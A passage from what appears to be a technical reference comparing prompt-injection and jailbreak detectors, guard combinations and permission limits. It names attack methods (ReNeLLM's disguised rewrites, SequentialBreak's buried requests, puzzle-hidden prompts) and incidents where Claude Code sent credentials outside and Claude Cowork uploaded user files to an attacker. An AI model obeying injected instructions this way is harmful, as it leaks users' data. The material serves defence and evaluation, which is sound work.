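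Choosing between detectors can't help much with attacks that none of them handles well. SCOUT missed 8 of the 22 attacks labelled "retrieval redirection", which apparently steer what an agent looks up, and those 8 were half of all its misses. GPT-4o missed 11 of the 22.

### Prediction compared with a plain cascade

Some of SCOUT's improvement comes simply from combining detectors. Zhang and colleagues also tested a cascade without the predictor, in which all the fast detectors vote and GPT-4o decides when they disagree too much.

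| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs passed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on every input | 11.8% | 97.9% | 656 s |
| Fast detectors only, majority vote | 25.1% | 71.8% | 26 s |
| Cascade without predictor | 9.0% | 93.3% | 463 s |
| Cascade with predictor but equal votes | 7.8% | 93.3% | 516 s |
| SCOUT | 6.3% | 92.8% | 395 s |

The cascade without the predictor missed 23 attacks, so it accounts for half of the improvement over GPT-4o alone. The predictor prevented another seven misses and cut the time by 15%, but added one false alarm. This is useful but modest evidence for prediction, especially because Zhang and colleagues chose SCOUT's threshold using the same 450 inputs. The comparison also doesn't cover the usual two-stage pipeline, because even the cascade without the predictor runs several fast detectors before it clears an input.

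SCOUT's results on outside benchmarks are mixed. With GPT-4o as the judge, SCOUT missed 2.6% of attacks on BIPIA, the e-mail and document benchmark that Mozilla.ai also used, while GPT-4o alone missed 4.4%. SCOUT was also more than five times as fast and passed far more harmless inputs. On IHEval, where instructions from different sources conflict, SCOUT missed 13.8% of attacks, while GPT-4o alone missed 0.8% but flagged 37% of harmless inputs. Most of the fast detectors were little better than chance on IHEval, so SCOUT had few good ones to choose from.

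### Which jailbreak defences add protection

SCOUT's detectors all check an input before the model acts on it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compares 15 defences of three kinds to test whether defences at different stages work better together. Input guards block suspicious prompts, input modifications change the prompt, for example by adding safety instructions, and output guards read the prompt and reply together and block harmful exchanges.

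They first ran 19 jailbreak methods against undefended models and chose five effective ones as representatives. Then they measured how much each defence reduced answers to 100 harmful requests. An attack on a request counted as successful if any try worked within the method's fixed limit, which ranged from 5 to 80 tries. The table gives the average reduction across the five methods and two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

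| Defences | Stage | Reduction in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Input | 54.0% |
| WildGuard | Input | 79.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | Input | 86.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard | Input | 82.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard | Input | 94.2% |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | Modification | 18.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | Output | 83.7% |
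| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, then reminder | Input and modification | 85.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard, then Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | Input and output | 94.6% |
| The same four guards with the reminder | All three | 96.7% |

Pairing Prompt Guard 2 with WildGuard comes closest to the arrangement this reference covers, since it combines a small classifier with a broader and much larger one. Adding Prompt Guard 2 cut the attack success rate by about a third compared with WildGuard alone. The pair added no measurable delay on Luo and Han's hardware.

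Adding output guards to a pair of input guards helped much more than adding the reminder, which increased the reduction by only about three percentage points. The reminder made no difference to the average when Luo and Han combined it with the output guards alone. But a second stage isn't always necessary. Three input guards did almost as well as two input and two output guards, perhaps because the third also caught attacks that the others missed.

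The input and output guards had nearly opposite weaknesses. ReNeLLM, which uses a language model to rewrite and disguise the request, succeeded on about half of the requests against the first pair of input guards but only about a tenth against the output guards. SequentialBreak, which places the request among a series of other tasks in one prompt, succeeded on about a fifth of requests against the same input guards and more than half against the output guards.

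In tests on two newer models, output guards added little security for GPT-5.4-mini and more for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and they caused more false alarms. The pair of Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard reduced attack success by 90.4% on GPT-5.4-mini and 84.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. With four guards at two stages, the reductions were 92.3% and 96.1%. The four guards wrongly rejected 18 to 20 of 250 harmless prompts that look risky, compared with 3 for the pair.

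Luo and Han tested only single prompts typed by a user, so their results don't apply to the poisoned e-mail or to intent spread over several turns. They also didn't test the guards against translated requests. Without any guard, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 88 of the 100 translated requests, while GPT-4o gave none. The risk from an unfamiliar language therefore depends on the guarded model as well as on the detectors.

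### Why two detectors can fail together

Detectors trained on the same examples tend to learn the same clues and have the same gaps in their training. Zhang and colleagues trained several of their detectors on one collection of mostly short, simple texts with a narrow range of attacks. Five of these detectors each missed between 35% and 74% of the attacks hidden in complex text. In a separate test, they trained a language model directly to classify inputs. It caught 97.6% of attacks on their own benchmark but only 25% to 47% on three others. A second classifier trained on the same data could easily have the same problem.

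A shared base model can also cause shared errors. Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard both derive from DeBERTa networks. Two detectors with the same base may split words into tokens in the same way and be weak in the same languages, even if they were trained on different attacks. In the SCOUT tests, DeBERTa missed none of the tool attacks, while DistilBERT, a different network trained on the same data, missed 31%. An LLM judge built on the guarded model may be misled by the same text as that model. These are good reasons to test for overlap, but they don't prove that it will be large.

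Adding detectors with similar weaknesses can make a voting system worse. When Zhang and colleagues added DistilBERT and another detector trained on the same data, SCOUT's miss rate rose from 6.3% to 10.2%. On its own, each new detector missed more than half of the hidden attacks, so their votes probably changed some verdicts to "harmless". Under block-on-either, an extra detector can't raise the miss rate because it can only add flags, but the operator may pay to run it and catch very few extra attacks.

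### How to measure the overlap

To measure overlap, an operator runs both detectors on every attack in a labelled test set. Each attack then has one of four outcomes: both catch it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. The second detector's extra catches are the attacks that it alone flags, and the common misses are those that neither flags. Out of all the attacks the first detector misses, the share that the second catches is

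1 − (common misses ÷ first detector's misses).

If the second detector catches a much smaller share of the attacks the first one missed than of all attacks, the two tend to miss the same attacks. In Meta's experiment with LlamaFirewall, the second detector caught 39% of the attacks the first one missed, compared with 57% of all attacks.

Separate miss rates usually don't determine how many attacks pass both detectors. In SCOUT's hidden category, DeBERTa missed 53 attacks and GPT-4o missed 20. DeBERTa could have caught all, some or none of GPT-4o's misses, so anywhere from 0 to 20 attacks passed both. If the errors were independent, the number would be about seven. For tool attacks, the number is zero because DeBERTa missed none, so it must have caught all nine that GPT-4o missed.

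Luo and Han's results allow a rough estimate for the first pair of input guards in their table and the pair of output guards. Each row below shows the share of requests where the attack succeeded. The expected rate assumes independent errors and is the product of the two separate rates divided by the rate without guards.

| Attack and guarded model | Input guards only | Output guards only | Both, expected | Both, measured |
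|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM on Vicuna | 48% | 11% | 5.8% | 4% |
| ReNeLLM on GPT-3.5 | 50% | 9% | 4.7% | 4% |
| SequentialBreak on Vicuna | 19% | 56% | 10.6% | 20% |
| SequentialBreak on GPT-3.5 | 21% | 55% | 11.6% | 16% |

For SequentialBreak on Vicuna, the output guards blocked none of the attacks that got past the input guards. The rise from 19% to 20% is probably random variation, since Luo and Han generated new replies in each test. The two pairs have no guard in common, so different products can still miss the same attacks. The ReNeLLM results show no sign of this overlap.

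These estimates are rough because attackers had many tries per request. A single attempt has to pass both pairs of guards, so if their errors were independent, the combined rate should be no higher than the expected rate, and often lower. The SequentialBreak result on Vicuna is therefore stronger evidence of overlap, and there may be a small overlap in the ReNeLLM results that these estimates don't show.

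Repeated tries can also hide a detector's value when it is tested alone. Prompt Guard 2 alone gave no protection against ReNeLLM on Vicuna, where the attack succeeded on 94% of requests, compared with 91% with no guard. Yet adding it to WildGuard lowered the attack's success rate from 60% to 43%. With up to 80 tries per request, some attempts will nearly always get past Prompt Guard 2. When WildGuard has already blocked most of the attempts, blocking a few more can be enough to stop the attack from succeeding on that request.

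An operator also needs a large test set to measure how many of the first detector's misses the second one catches. If the first detector misses 5% of attacks, 200 attacks will produce only about ten misses. If the second detector catches seven of those, the true share it catches could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Around 2,000 attacks would produce about 100 misses and narrow that range considerably.

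### A limit on filters weaker than the model

Testing cannot show that a lightweight filter will catch every attack. Ball et al. (2025) prove in *On the impossibility of separating intelligence from judgment* that, for some language models, an attacker can efficiently create harmful prompts that no input filter with less computing power than the model can reliably tell from harmless ones.

The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take a set amount of computing time to solve, with no substantial shortcut even with many computers. If a prompt's meaning is hidden in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, the filter can't determine whether the meaning is harmful. It can either let the prompt through or block it along with harmless prompts that contain similar puzzles.

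Adding another weak filter doesn't avoid this limit, because two filters and the rule that combines them count as one larger filter. The proof still applies if that larger filter is weaker than the model. However, it shows only that such models and prompts exist. It doesn't establish how often a particular detector will fail, or that today's chatbots can solve the puzzles used in the proof. It also doesn't cover detectors with as much computing power as the model, and it doesn't cover activation probes because they use the guarded model's own computations.

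### What repeated attempts do to a low miss rate

Attackers can also try repeatedly. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These figures measure the resistance of the model and its built-in defences, not a separate guard pipeline, but repeated attempts are a problem for any defence that sometimes fails.

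If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table compares this formula with figures for four Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the Opus 4.5 figures, and Schneier (2026) quotes those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The test for those two models differed from the one for Opus 4.7, so the table doesn't show how much each version improved.

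| Model | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts | Predicted if attempts are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | about 10% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, most clearly for Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts. This is probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If attacks always succeed in one situation out of 20 and never in the rest, the success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100. Rounding could explain the smaller gap for Opus 4.7, because a true single-attempt rate of 0.06% would give about 6% after 100 attempts.

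Extra safeguards reduce the risk from repeated attempts but may leave it high. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a more constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. Operators therefore need results from environments like their own, which can be hard to find. VentureBeat compared four companies' safety documents and found results for multiple attempts only in Anthropic's.

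An attacker who makes ten independent attempts against a detector that catches 95% of attacks has a 40% chance of getting past it at least once. A deterministic classifier always gives the same result for the same text, so the attacker has to change something between attempts. People who adapt to a defence can find weaknesses that fixed tests miss, and Anthropic finds that human researchers do this better than automated systems. An operator should therefore treat any published catch rate as optimistic.

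Repeated attempts give the operator a warning. If a detector catches 95% of attacks, an attacker needs 20 attempts on average to get one through, and the detector flags the other 19. The operator can suspend an account after several flags, which works well against a user who keeps trying to jailbreak the support assistant. It works less well against poisoned e-mails, because a stranger can send each one from a new address.

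### Why leaky detectors are still useful

Some security specialists conclude that detectors like these are nearly worthless. *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026) repeats Willison's remark that in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". The post is on the website of a company that sells access controls, so its author has an interest in the argument, but the argument is sound when a detector is the only defense between an attacker and a customer database.

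An operator can also limit what the assistant's tools can do. If the support assistant's database account has no permission to delete tables, the damaging command fails whether an attacker or a mistake produced it. If the e-mail tool can send messages only to staff and registered customers, the poisoned e-mail can't make the assistant forward records to any other address. These limits don't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't get around them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses detectors alongside FIDES, a system that tracks where information comes from and enforces fixed rules on where it may go.

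Limits on what an agent can access and send can also stop attacks that give a detector almost nothing to find. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent login credentials to an outside server. Anthropic reports that Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 trials. The request came from the user, so even a detector that compares actions with the user's goal had no mismatch to flag. Blocking unapproved outgoing traffic and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped the attack.

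Asking a person to approve each action is a weaker limit. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Technical limits can also have flaws. Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, could send data only to approved addresses, one of which was Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic then restricted the connection to the user's own session. A detector that flagged the malicious file would have stopped the attack despite the flaw.

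Detectors also help prevent harm that the assistant could do within its permissions. It must be able to e-mail customers, so an injection could make it send one customer's details to another without breaking any rule about recipients. A detector that catches most injections makes this less frequent. The role-play request uses no tools, so permission limits can't stop it, and the operator has to rely on the jailbreak detector and the model's own refusals.
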